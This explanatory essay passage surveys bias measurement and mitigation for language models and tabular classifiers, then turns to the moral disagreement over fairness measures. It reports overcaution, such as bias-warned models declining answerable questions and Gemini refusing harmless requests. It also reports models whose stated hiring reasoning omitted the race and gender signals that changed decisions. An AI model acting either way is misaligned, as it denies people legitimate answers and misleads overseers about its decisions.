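A model can easily get a bias score of zero without answering well. A model that always replied "can't be determined" would score zero, and one that chose randomly between the grandson and the grandfather would score zero on average. Accuracy on both versions of the question therefore matters as much as the bias score.

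Recent models rarely guess from stereotypes when the text doesn't answer the question. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found errors on at most 2.3% of these unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, the error rate ranged from 7% to 29%, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of those errors were "unknown" answers, where the models declined to draw a conclusion that the text supported.

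A good BBQ score is also weak evidence that a model lacks other kinds of bias. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, found that Qwen3-4B showed almost no lean towards gender stereotypes on BBQ's unanswerable questions. But on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, the same model rated the more stereotypical sentence as likelier in 57.5% of the gender pairs, where 50% would be neutral. Neither test measures bias in decisions about people.

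Tests based on a model's decisions have a different weakness, because a model can pass them while deciding badly. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms that people use to screen résumés. Several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A screener that gives every applicant the same rating satisfies demographic parity but cannot identify the qualified ones.

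### Pretraining text

Only the developer can change the pretraining text, by filtering out biased passages or adding balanced ones, such as copies of sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. But a model must be exposed to stereotypes to recognise them. A model that had never seen women associated with shopping could not explain why a joke about it was sexist. Because pretraining is expensive to repeat, researchers have mostly studied whether bias in a pretrained model, or the removal of that bias, carries over to later tasks.

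In early experiments described in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers reduced a model's bias on one or more tasks, then replaced its final layer and trained it on a new task with no further bias correction. The tasks included detecting hate speech and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The researchers concluded that the approach worked well enough to pursue.

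In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues found that reducing a model's bias before task-specific training did little to reduce discrimination afterwards on two classification tasks. Bias in the data for each task explained the final disparities better than the model's earlier bias did.

Newer studies, unlike earlier ones, seem to show that a model's biases persist when it is adapted through prompts. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) warns people who adapt a model this way to consider how fair it was to begin with. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports strong correlations between a model's biases before and after prompting for gender, age, appearance and socioeconomic status, and moderate ones for nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Changing the examples in the prompt did not remove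 the correlation.

The findings are compatible because fine-tuning and prompting adapt a model differently. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new labels, which can overwrite old associations or add new ones. Prompting doesn't change the weights. Most people now adapt language models by prompting, so the newer studies describe common practice better. But a correlation shows only that bias persists after prompting, and doesn't prove that a correction would persist too.

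*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a change to the weights that reduced bias in pretrained Llama and Mistral models. The same change also sharply reduced bias in versions that had already been through post-training, with almost no loss on standard language tests. This is decent evidence that post-training leaves the underlying associations in place. The researchers go further, suggesting that any model later trained from an unbiased base would be essentially unbiased. But they applied the correction after post-training, and Steed and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it would survive if applied before.

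### Post-training

The developer controls post-training, but anyone with the weights can do more of it. Preference training, one common form, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the model more likely to produce the better one. Whoever writes or rates the answers, whether company staff or members of the public, decides what the model learns to treat as fair.

Preference training can make a model much less accurate. Lan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GenderAlign, a set of dialogues about gender with preferred and rejected replies. The model's accuracy on BBQ's gender questions fell from 75% to 35% on the unanswerable ones and from 81% to 39% on the answerable ones. Another preference method, BiasDPO, raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 75% to 80% and left it unchanged on the answerable ones, but the model's average on three tests of general ability fell from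 75.5% to 67.5%. Lan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have got the best results from either of these.

The Acmite method is meant to limit the damage by using one list of stereotypes both to train the correction and to decide when to apply it. The list contains 3,953 gender stereotypes drawn from two existing datasets, each paired with a fair counterpart. For example, the counterpart to the claim that women lack technical competence is a statement that technical competence depends on a person's skills.

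During training, the model predicts the same response under three conditions: with nothing added to the task, with a stereotype added, and with the fair counterpart added. Training leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small add-on, called an adapter, to

minimise L + λ₁ × D(stereotype, neutral) + λ₂ × D(stereotype, fair).

L is the error in reproducing a good response when nothing has been added to the input, and reducing it preserves the model's ability to do the task. D measures how far two sets of next-word probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. Reducing the two D terms trains the model to respond as it would without the stereotype. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ work like the λ in the lender's fairness penalty.

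When the model is in use, a program compares each incoming message with the list of stereotypes and switches the adapter on only if the message is similar enough to one of them. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Phi-4-mini scored 77.2% without the adapter, 69.2% with it always on, and 76.9% with selective use. Under selective use, the adapter came on for fewer than 1% of the science and arithmetic questions.

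The reductions in bias were consistent but modest. Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the stereotypical sentence on CrowS-Pairs fell from 63.4% to 59.4%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 57.5% to 56.3%. Llama also lost about three points on arithmetic. The method so far covers only stereotypes about men and women, and its switch may miss cases where nothing in the text resembles a stereotype, such as a résumé with a woman's first name at the top.

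### Editing internal representations

The best comparison between prompts and internal edits comes from a study of hiring. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it as *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

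These instructions seemed to work in a bare version of the task, where the four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

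The gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would have struggled to predict these results from the wording.

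The internal edit works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes each word. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about white people and for otherwise similar texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

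v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the activation's value along that direction. If the values averaged 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b would be 2, and the edit would set every value to 2. The researchers did the same for sex. A simpler edit that set the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1, even though the directions came from short invented scenarios rather than résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, where deleting names would not have helped. Howard University and Morehouse College suggested a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory a white one. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

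This is good evidence that an internal edit can work where instructions fail, but only people with access to the model's internals can make one. Karvonen and Marks could test prompts on the commercial models but could not edit those models, and neither can an employer who uses one. The study also covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and most of its prompts lacked the detailed job description used in real screening. Removing one direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the model in a more complex form, much as postcodes still revealed an applicant's group in the lender's case.

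### The system prompt

The system prompt is the tool that most deployers have for reducing bias. It costs almost nothing, and they can change it in minutes. But *Bias after Prompting* compares several prompts meant to reduce bias and finds that none works consistently across models, tasks and groups.

A common side effect of reducing bias is excessive caution. Ramineni and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B to be aware of possible bias and to rely only on the text. Chen, Luo and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B to avoid bias.

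| Model and prompt | Errors on unanswerable BBQ questions | Errors on answerable BBQ questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, plain prompt | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, bias warning | 0.2% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain prompt | 8.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, bias warning | 10.2% | 23.3% |

The warning made Llama worse on both kinds of question, but it would have looked like a success to someone who checked only the bias score on the unanswerable ones. That score improved from 0.041 to 0.018 because Llama's mistakes were more evenly split between the two groups.

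Models can also follow the rules in a prompt in the wrong way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o to write short programs that made decisions about people, such as whether a defendant was likely to reoffend. They generated 100 programs for each setting and ran them on real records, changing one protected attribute at a time. They counted a program as biased if the change altered the result for more than 10% of people.

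When GPT-4o could choose which facts to use, 74% of its programs for predicting reoffending depended on sex and 7% on race. When it was asked what information the task required before it saw the available columns, the share depending on sex fell to 58%, but the share depending on race rose to 80%. The biased share fell to zero only when the prompt named the protected attribute and explained what that meant, and it did so for every attribute in all three datasets.

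GPT-4o got that perfect score because it tended to leave out the named attribute, which is the only thing the test changes. In the US census data, a program would pass if it ignored sex but used the column recording whether someone is a husband or a wife. This is fairness through unawareness again, with the weakness Hardt and colleagues identified. The test can usefully detect programs that use a protected attribute directly, but it can't show that a program treats groups fairly.

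Showing GPT-4o three sample programs, each with written reasoning about which attributes to use, reduced bias nearly as much as naming the attribute. The share of income programs that depended on age fell from 99% to 6%. Similar samples without the reasoning reduced it only to 92%.

### Checking and revising answers

Anyone who receives a model's answers can check them for bias before acting on them. Chen, Tang and Storer tested this on programs written by a language model. A second copy of the model audited each program and a third rewrote it, for up to five rounds. The auditor's input included the measured share of people whose result changed with the protected attribute. The share of income programs that depended on sex fell from 78% to 4%, but 47% still depended on age, perhaps because the model did not always treat using age as a fault.

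Another approach is to generate several answers and take a vote. Voting removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model gives the stereotyped answer more often than any other, voting makes that answer even more likely to be chosen. BiasTrace, a method by Ramineni and colleagues, therefore filters the answers first. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the reasoning behind each of eight answers and discards those whose reasoning seems likely to lead to a biased conclusion. The method then takes a vote among the remaining answers.

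| Stereotyped errors on BBQ | One answer | Vote among all eight | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.4% | 12.4% | 7.4% |

Accuracy also rose, from 66% to 77% for Llama-3-8B, so the filter did not work by making the model avoid answering. Its signs of bias came from an analysis of about 125,000 pieces of reasoning by larger Qwen3 models. Openly stereotyped statements predicted biased answers poorly overall. The strongest predictor was what the researchers call overthinking, in which the reasoning repeatedly expresses doubt and returns to the same options. Warning the model about bias made biased answers rarer but strengthened their link to overthinking.

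These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the judge was far larger than the models it was correcting and the researchers developed and tested the filter on the same set of questions. Generating eight answers and eight judgements also takes much more computation than generating one answer. Chen, Luo and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no outside judge. One model answers as a member of each group and as a neutral member of the public, revises those answers over several rounds, and then settles on a conclusion. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced errors on unanswerable questions from 8.1% to 1.5% and left errors on answerable ones at about 13%.

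Reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal bias in its decisions about individuals. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations that commercial models gave for their hiring decisions and found no mention of race or gender, even where the gaps between groups were significant. They looked most closely at 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender there either. Each explanation sounded reasonable alone, and the bias appeared only when they compared many decisions. A deployer therefore has to test its system on many matched applications as well as checking single answers.

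### When groups should be treated differently

All these methods assume that a difference in treatment is a fault. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after a correction based on that assumption affected the wrong requests. The app had begun generating these pictures three weeks earlier, and users soon complained about historical images, including racially diverse Nazis.

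Google's explanation, Prabhakar Raghavan's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), describes two mistakes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or dog walkers probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan does not say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both, so the episode doesn't show which would have been safer. The aim was reasonable for the requests Google had in mind, but the tuning failed because a general-purpose product also receives requests that its developers did not consider.

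Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the usual fairness tests encourage models to treat groups alike even when they should be treated differently. A model that never distinguished between groups would get a perfect score on 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models. The paper introduces eight new tests of 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats groups alike in half of the questions and differently in the other half. For example, US law allows a synagogue hiring an executive director to restrict its search to Reform Jews.

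Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness asks how often the model is right to draw a distinction:

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where there should be none).

A model that never distinguished between groups would score zero on difference awareness. A model that always did, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

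Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on the older benchmarks but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Prompts to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, sometimes by making correct answers wrong. For example, an instruction to be fair would change a model's correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation to an answer that neither sex was.

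Newer models have the same trouble, but a change in procedure helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had each model first classify whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons. It almost always beat ordinary prompts against bias, though giving GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.1 two worked examples from the same test was also very effective. Giving a model the right answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer.

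The 28 wins are only in difference awareness, a score that a model can raise by drawing distinctions too freely. They also come from the four tests in which the right answer depends on values. In one, the model is asked whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black Americans among university teachers, and "yes" counts as correct because they are underrepresented. Many people would disagree, and Wang and colleagues advise users to pick only the tests whose values they share. A higher score on these four tests therefore partly reflects how often a model agrees with the people who wrote them.

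## What comparisons between the stages show

The strongest evidence on which stage works best comes from models like the lender's, which score people from tabular data, rather than from language models. Researchers had widely assumed post-processing was the weak option, perhaps because it is so simple, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested those claims on a large scale, though Hardt had helped invent the method the papers claimed to beat.

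### A test of group thresholds

The study used four ordinary learning methods: gradient boosting (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the last), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Cruz and Hardt ran each one alone and with each of five fairness methods that was compatible with it, which made 20 combinations. Two of the fairness methods were pre-processing methods: learned representations and the removal of correlations with the protected attribute. The other three were in-processing methods: two versions of the reductions method, and FairGBM, which builds fairness limits into gradient boosting.

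In each of 11 scenarios, they trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which produced 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total. Ten scenarios used five US census datasets of 0.6 to 2.3 million records, on income, employment, commuting, health insurance and moving house. They used each of these datasets twice, once with four racial groups and once with the two largest. The eleventh scenario used a smaller survey of medical care.

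Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in earlier comparisons. One was to require exactly equal error rates from post-processing while allowing other methods to leave a gap. For the lender, exact equality lowers accuracy from 79% to 74.5%, so another method that left a ten-point gap and got 76% of decisions right would look better. But if post-processing may also leave a ten-point gap, the lender can approve group B's high and middle bands plus about six people from the low band, and get 78% right. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

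The other error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. If a researcher applies a new fairness method to gradient boosting but sets thresholds on a logistic regression, the difference in results may come from the boosting. "Unprocessing" addresses this by taking the scores of a model trained for fairness and choosing the most accurate threshold for each group, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are without the constraint, so researchers can compare them directly with an ordinary model's.

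In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate. They then set group thresholds on that model for every permitted gap, in steps of one point, and compared the results with all the original models on fresh records. The model with group thresholds matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within statistical error. Pre-processing did poorly. Learned representations could make error rates nearly equal, but accuracy fell sharply.

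This evidence is strong, but it supports a narrower claim than "post-processing beats fair training". In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method before the researchers reset its thresholds. Cruz and Hardt infer that those methods produced more accurate scores, possibly because some of them use far more computation. They advise getting the best scores available by any means, then equalising error rates at the end.

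The advice also has limits. All the data was tabular, and the smallest dataset gave the least certain results. Narla's failures with tiny groups are a reason for caution with small datasets. Cruz and Hardt measured only equalized odds, so a lender can't learn from the study how best to meet demographic parity. They took the recorded outcomes as true, which is safer for a survey answer about income than for an arrest or a hiring decision. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' groups, or isn't allowed to use them, can't apply the method that performed best.

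### How stable the rankings are

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) compared seven in-processing methods and found that a method's rank can depend on settings that have nothing to do with fairness. An earlier benchmark had named one of them, HSIC, the best overall after trying a single configuration and pooling the results from several datasets. Ganesh and colleagues reran the benchmark's code with other learning rates, model sizes and batch sizes (the number of cases the model processes at a time). On US census income data, some rivals then did as well as HSIC or better. HSIC also lost its lead on two small datasets, probably because it compares people within a batch and small datasets came with small batches. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while adversarial debiasing,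 unremarkable elsewhere, gave good results. After tuning, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset.

The choice can still matter a great deal to individuals. For 17% of people in the income data, predictions differed between models that had similar accuracy and no mitigation. With mitigation, the share was 28% to 47%, depending on the method. Two developers could report the same accuracy and nearly the same gap between groups, yet make different predictions for a third of applicants.

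Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared all three stages in a harder setting. They trained models on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The software that generated these records added enough random noise to limit how much any one person's data could affect them, a guarantee known as differential privacy. They tested eight fairness methods on four datasets, with three learning methods and 12 levels of privacy. They scored each result by its distance from perfect prediction with no fairness gap, weighting the two equally. The best post-processing method beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of matched comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79%.

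The researchers attribute this result to the other methods having to learn a correction from distorted data, while post-processing uses whatever useful signal survives in the predictions. Post-processing also seemed to have an advantage because it used real records to set its adjustments, but the researchers' conclusions did not change when they used privacy-protected records instead.

The benefit depended on the measure, however. Across the eight methods, mitigation narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 73% of comparisons and the gap in selection rates in 74%. It narrowed the gap in overall accuracy in only 40%, and that gap grew by two points on average.

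Both comparisons of stages therefore favour post-processing, and both found learned representations costly. Ganesh and colleagues can't confirm or contradict this, since they tested only in-processing, mainly for demographic parity. But their results are a reason to trust Cruz and Hardt's 50 random settings per combination more than the mostly default settings in the synthetic-data benchmark. (Angelozzi and Arcolezi did tune the in-processing methods in a separate check, and the overall ranking held.)

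Post-processing lost about a quarter of the comparisons in one study and none in the other. I suspect the version of the method explains part of the difference. The equalized-odds tool in the synthetic-data benchmark randomly flips yes-or-no predictions until error rates match, so it discards the detail in the scores and can't allow a small gap.

### When fairness costs accuracy

Adding a fairness limit can never raise the best accuracy a model could reach on a given set of records, because a limit only rules options out. How much accuracy is lost depends on the fairness measure. When base rates differ between groups, better prediction can't eliminate the loss from demographic parity, but it tends to reduce the loss from equalized odds. Sometimes no loss is visible, as with the lender's middle band, and Ganesh and colleagues found no clear trade-off on many of their datasets. Training also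 often misses the best possible model, which leaves room to improve both accuracy and fairness. Some of Cruz and Hardt's fairness-trained models were more accurate on new records than the models trained without a fairness limit.

One exception arises when the records are wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training with a fairness constraint can then recover the model that most accurately predicts the true outcomes. For example, suppose a new lender has 200 applicants in each of two groups, half of whom have savings. In both groups, 80% of savers and 20% of the others repay, but the records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters.

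| Policy | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve savers in group A only | 77.5% | 65% | 80% and 0% |
| Approve savers in both groups | 72.5% | 80% | 80% and 80% |

Ordinary training picks the first policy because only 40% of group B's savers appear to repay. An equal opportunity constraint rules that policy out, so training picks the second. The constraint appears to lower accuracy by five points but actually raises it by 15. It works because group B's repayers were equally likely to be falsely recorded as not repaying whether or not they were savers, so savers still make up 80% of the group's recorded repayers.

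The choice of measure is critical here. Requiring equalized odds would rule out the better policy, since its recorded false positive rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. If the missing repayers had been dropped from the records instead of relabeled as defaulters, those rates would match and equalized odds would work too. The stage matters less, because lowering the threshold for group B gives the same policy as constrained training. Akpinar and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly when the theorem's conditions held.

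Those conditions are demanding, because the groups must have the same true base rate, ordinary random errors must be equally common in both, and the bias must not be too severe. If the records mislabelled four in five of group B's repayers, refusing everyone would satisfy equal opportunity and look more accurate than approving savers. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data and other types of model, but still requires the most accurate model to be fair in the first place.

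Training with a fairness constraint also takes a lot of data. In simulations where some of the smaller group's good outcomes were missing, Akpinar and colleagues used equalized odds to train a simple model with seven parameters. It agreed with the ideal model on 98% of new cases when trained on 30,000 examples, but on only 84% when trained on 300. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better whenever a fifth or less of the smaller group's good outcomes were missing. Unequal base rates were a bigger problem. When the true rate of good outcomes was 80% in the larger group and 50% in the smaller, the constrained model agreed with the ideal one on only 42% of the smaller group's cases.

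To check these conditions, a developer needs evidence from outside the biased records, such as the audit study that Sariola and colleagues used to correct their test labels. Without it, the developer can't tell whether a drop in measured accuracy means that the model has become less accurate or that it has stopped reproducing errors in the records.

### The placements side by side

The table compares the main placements on six considerations, besides accuracy, that matter in choosing where to intervene. The entries on visibility are judgements, since no experiment has measured visibility.

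| | Choice of target | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Task definition and records of other outcomes | Training data | Training procedure and data | Scores or decisions, with some past outcomes |
| Use of protected attributes | To check results | To change the data | Usually during training | To set thresholds, then at every decision |
| Computing cost | One ordinary training run per target | Somewhat more than ordinary training | From slightly more to 100 times as much | Very little; finding thresholds usually takes seconds |
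| Effect on later uses | Every use inherits the target | Every model trained on the data inherits the change | Every use of the model inherits it | None; the original scores remain |
| Ease of reversal | Requires retraining | Requires retraining | Requires retraining, or new thresholds | Immediate |
| Visibility to outsiders | Easy to state, but often confidential | Hidden without the data or a record of changes | Hidden without the training details | Easy to check if the deployer discloses the thresholds |

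In-processing can be reversed after training. On the census income task, unprocessing returned fairness-trained models to roughly the accuracy and disparity of ordinary ones. A customer that receives scores and knows people's groups could do the same, so a developer can't assume that fairness built into training will last once the model is in use. Supplying only decisions makes the correction harder for customers to undo, but also harder for them to fix if it is wrong.

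In language models, a system prompt is as easy to reverse as a threshold, while post-training, like in-processing, passes to every customer.

### Where people intervene

Counts of research and software disagree about which stage is most popular.

| What the researchers counted | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 papers on mitigation for tabular data (Hort and colleagues) | 123 | 212 | 56 |
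| 95 studies of software fairness (Nepomuceno and Petrillo) | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| 204 code repositories, all uses of fairness tools (Das and colleagues) | 66% | 63% | 43% |
| Real-world projects among those repositories, mitigation only (Das and colleagues) | 37.9% | 44.8% | 17.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Hort and colleagues collected papers about methods that reduce bias. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, searched for studies that mention both software and fairness, and classed anything done after training as post-processing, including testing and explaining a model. Testing is a major concern of software engineers, so the 45 studies classed as post-processing did not necessarily all adjust outputs or thresholds.

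Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, looked at public code that uses any of 13 fairness toolkits. The most common use was work on the data, but this category includes detecting bias as well as reducing it. One of their examples only converts a file of comments into another format, which they acknowledge has no effect on fairness. About 71% of the repositories were tutorials or experiments. Among the 60 that addressed real problems, in-processing was the most common form of mitigation, as in the survey of 341 papers.

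The available tools follow a similar pattern. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, of which only 32% were still actively maintained. About half of the active tools supported in-processing, slightly more than supported pre-processing. People may choose a stage because toolkits support it, so its popularity is poor evidence that it works well. The stage that did best in the two comparisons is the least used for mitigation in both the papers and the real-world code.

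Few studies examine the choice of target. Only six of Nepomuceno and Petrillo's 95 studies dealt with defining the problem. Neither comparison of the stages included a change of target, so their rankings leave out the change that removed most of the measured bias from the hospital software.

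## Moral disagreement about fairness, and whether developers may settle it

Every comparison of the stages started from a given measure of fairness. Someone has to choose that measure, and people who understand the mathematics still disagree about which one to use.

Some of the disagreement arises because lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "fair" in different senses. Mulligan and colleagues attribute some of the bitterness of the COMPAS dispute to confusion about how each side was assessing fairness. Agreeing on terms would clear up the confusion, but a moral disagreement would remain, because each measure of fairness makes sense only under certain assumptions.

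| Measure | What someone who relies on it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The recorded difference between the groups is false, or ought not to count |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | The recorded outcomes are right, and people with the same outcome deserve the same chances |
| Calibration | The recorded outcomes are right, and a score should be equally good evidence about anyone |
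| Individual fairness | Somebody can say which people are relevantly similar |

### Two views of the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that matter for a decision from the measurements available. A college might want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it can observe only something like a survey score. The view they call "what you see is what you get" holds that such measurements are accurate enough to use as they are. The view they call "we're all equal" holds that the groups have much the same qualities, and that any gap in the measurements comes from biased measuring.

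Suppose a college admits everyone who scores 600 or more on an entrance test, and group B's applicants average 50 points less than group A's. If the gap reflects a real difference in ability, the common cut-off treats equally able people alike. If the test understates group B's ability by 50 points, an applicant from group B who scores 560 is as able as one from group A who scores 610, but the college admits only the applicant from group A. Lowering group B's cut-off to 550 would correct that error, but it would treat equally able people differently if the gap is real. Friedler and colleagues prove more generally that treating people with similar measurements similarly is fair if the measurements are accurate. They also show that equalising the groups' results prevents discrimination if the groups are truly alike, and that each method can do harm under the other's assumption.

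Evidence sometimes shows which view is right. In the audit study of age discrimination, the résumés were comparable by design, so the gap in callbacks had to come from the employers. Criminal records are harder to interpret, because they depend on policing as well as conduct. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses the example of biased arrest records to explain why people have to make assumptions about true reoffending rates, which they usually can't measure.

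The gap may also be partly bias and partly real. If 20 of the college's 50 points are bias and 30 are real, a cut-off of 600 is 20 points too strict for group B, and a cut-off of 550 is 30 points too lenient. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that bias can add to real differences. They say that people who suspect bias often assume the groups are equal anyway, because they cannot measure the real part.

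"We're all equal" has another reading, which no test data could refute. A college may accept that one group is less well prepared but conclude that this shouldn't count against applicants, because it results from neighbourhood schools they didn't choose. Friedler and colleagues connect this to the work of John Roemer, who held that people should answer for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. The disagreement is then partly about timing. A college that wants to reward achievement up to the age of 18 will use the scores as they stand, while one that wants to offset unequal schooling will not. The second college also takes on a duty to help the students it admits, since some will struggle without support if the difference in preparation is real.

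### Error rates and the cost of mistakes

Even people who trust the records can disagree about whether scores or mistakes matter more. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. In one example, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby has been sleeping. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but still recommends the injections, because untreated rabies kills. The right action depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the evidence. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

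Hellman therefore compares each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. This ratio can reflect how someone weighs the two mistakes, as in the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying the maxim only to white defendants would be discrimination. By ProPublica's figures, the COMPAS ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45 to 28) and about 0.5 for white defendants (23 to 48).

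Hellman concedes that this comparison can mislead. When the lender approves only the high band, the ratio is 1.5 in group A and 0.12 in group B because more of group A is in that band, even though the lender applies the same standard to everybody. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but don't amount to it by themselves. They are therefore a reason to check whether the records are biased or the system compounds an earlier injustice.

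Someone who wants equal error rates could reply that this gives too little weight to the people harmed by mistakes. Among Broward County defendants who were not later rearrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Whatever the threshold, people who are wrongly labeled are treated worse because of what others do. This is a good objection, but any defendant whom a statistical score misjudges can make it, so it supports better prediction, or less reliance on prediction, at least as much as it supports equal error rates.

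### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) uses one thought experiment to challenge nearly all the group measures. People each receive a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for everyone whose coin has a better than even chance of landing heads. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labelled chances imply.

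| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The program ignores which room people are in, and no other program could be expected to predict better. Yet even with equal base rates, it violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Of the 11 measures Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration.

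The argument is logically strong, because if a perfectly fair procedure can violate a measure, fairness doesn't always require that measure. It is less clear how much this shows about lending or bail. Hedden acknowledges that race and sex influence people's circumstances and behaviour, while a room does not. A lender also scores an applicant by generalising from similar people, whereas a coin's label describes that particular coin. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden whose thesis is that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. If so, a measure that is irrelevant to coins might still be necessary for people. Hedden already accepts that violating a measure can be evidence of unfairness, so his best answer is to ask why fairness would require the measure even when a violation isn't a sign of some other wrong, such as the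 use of proxies.

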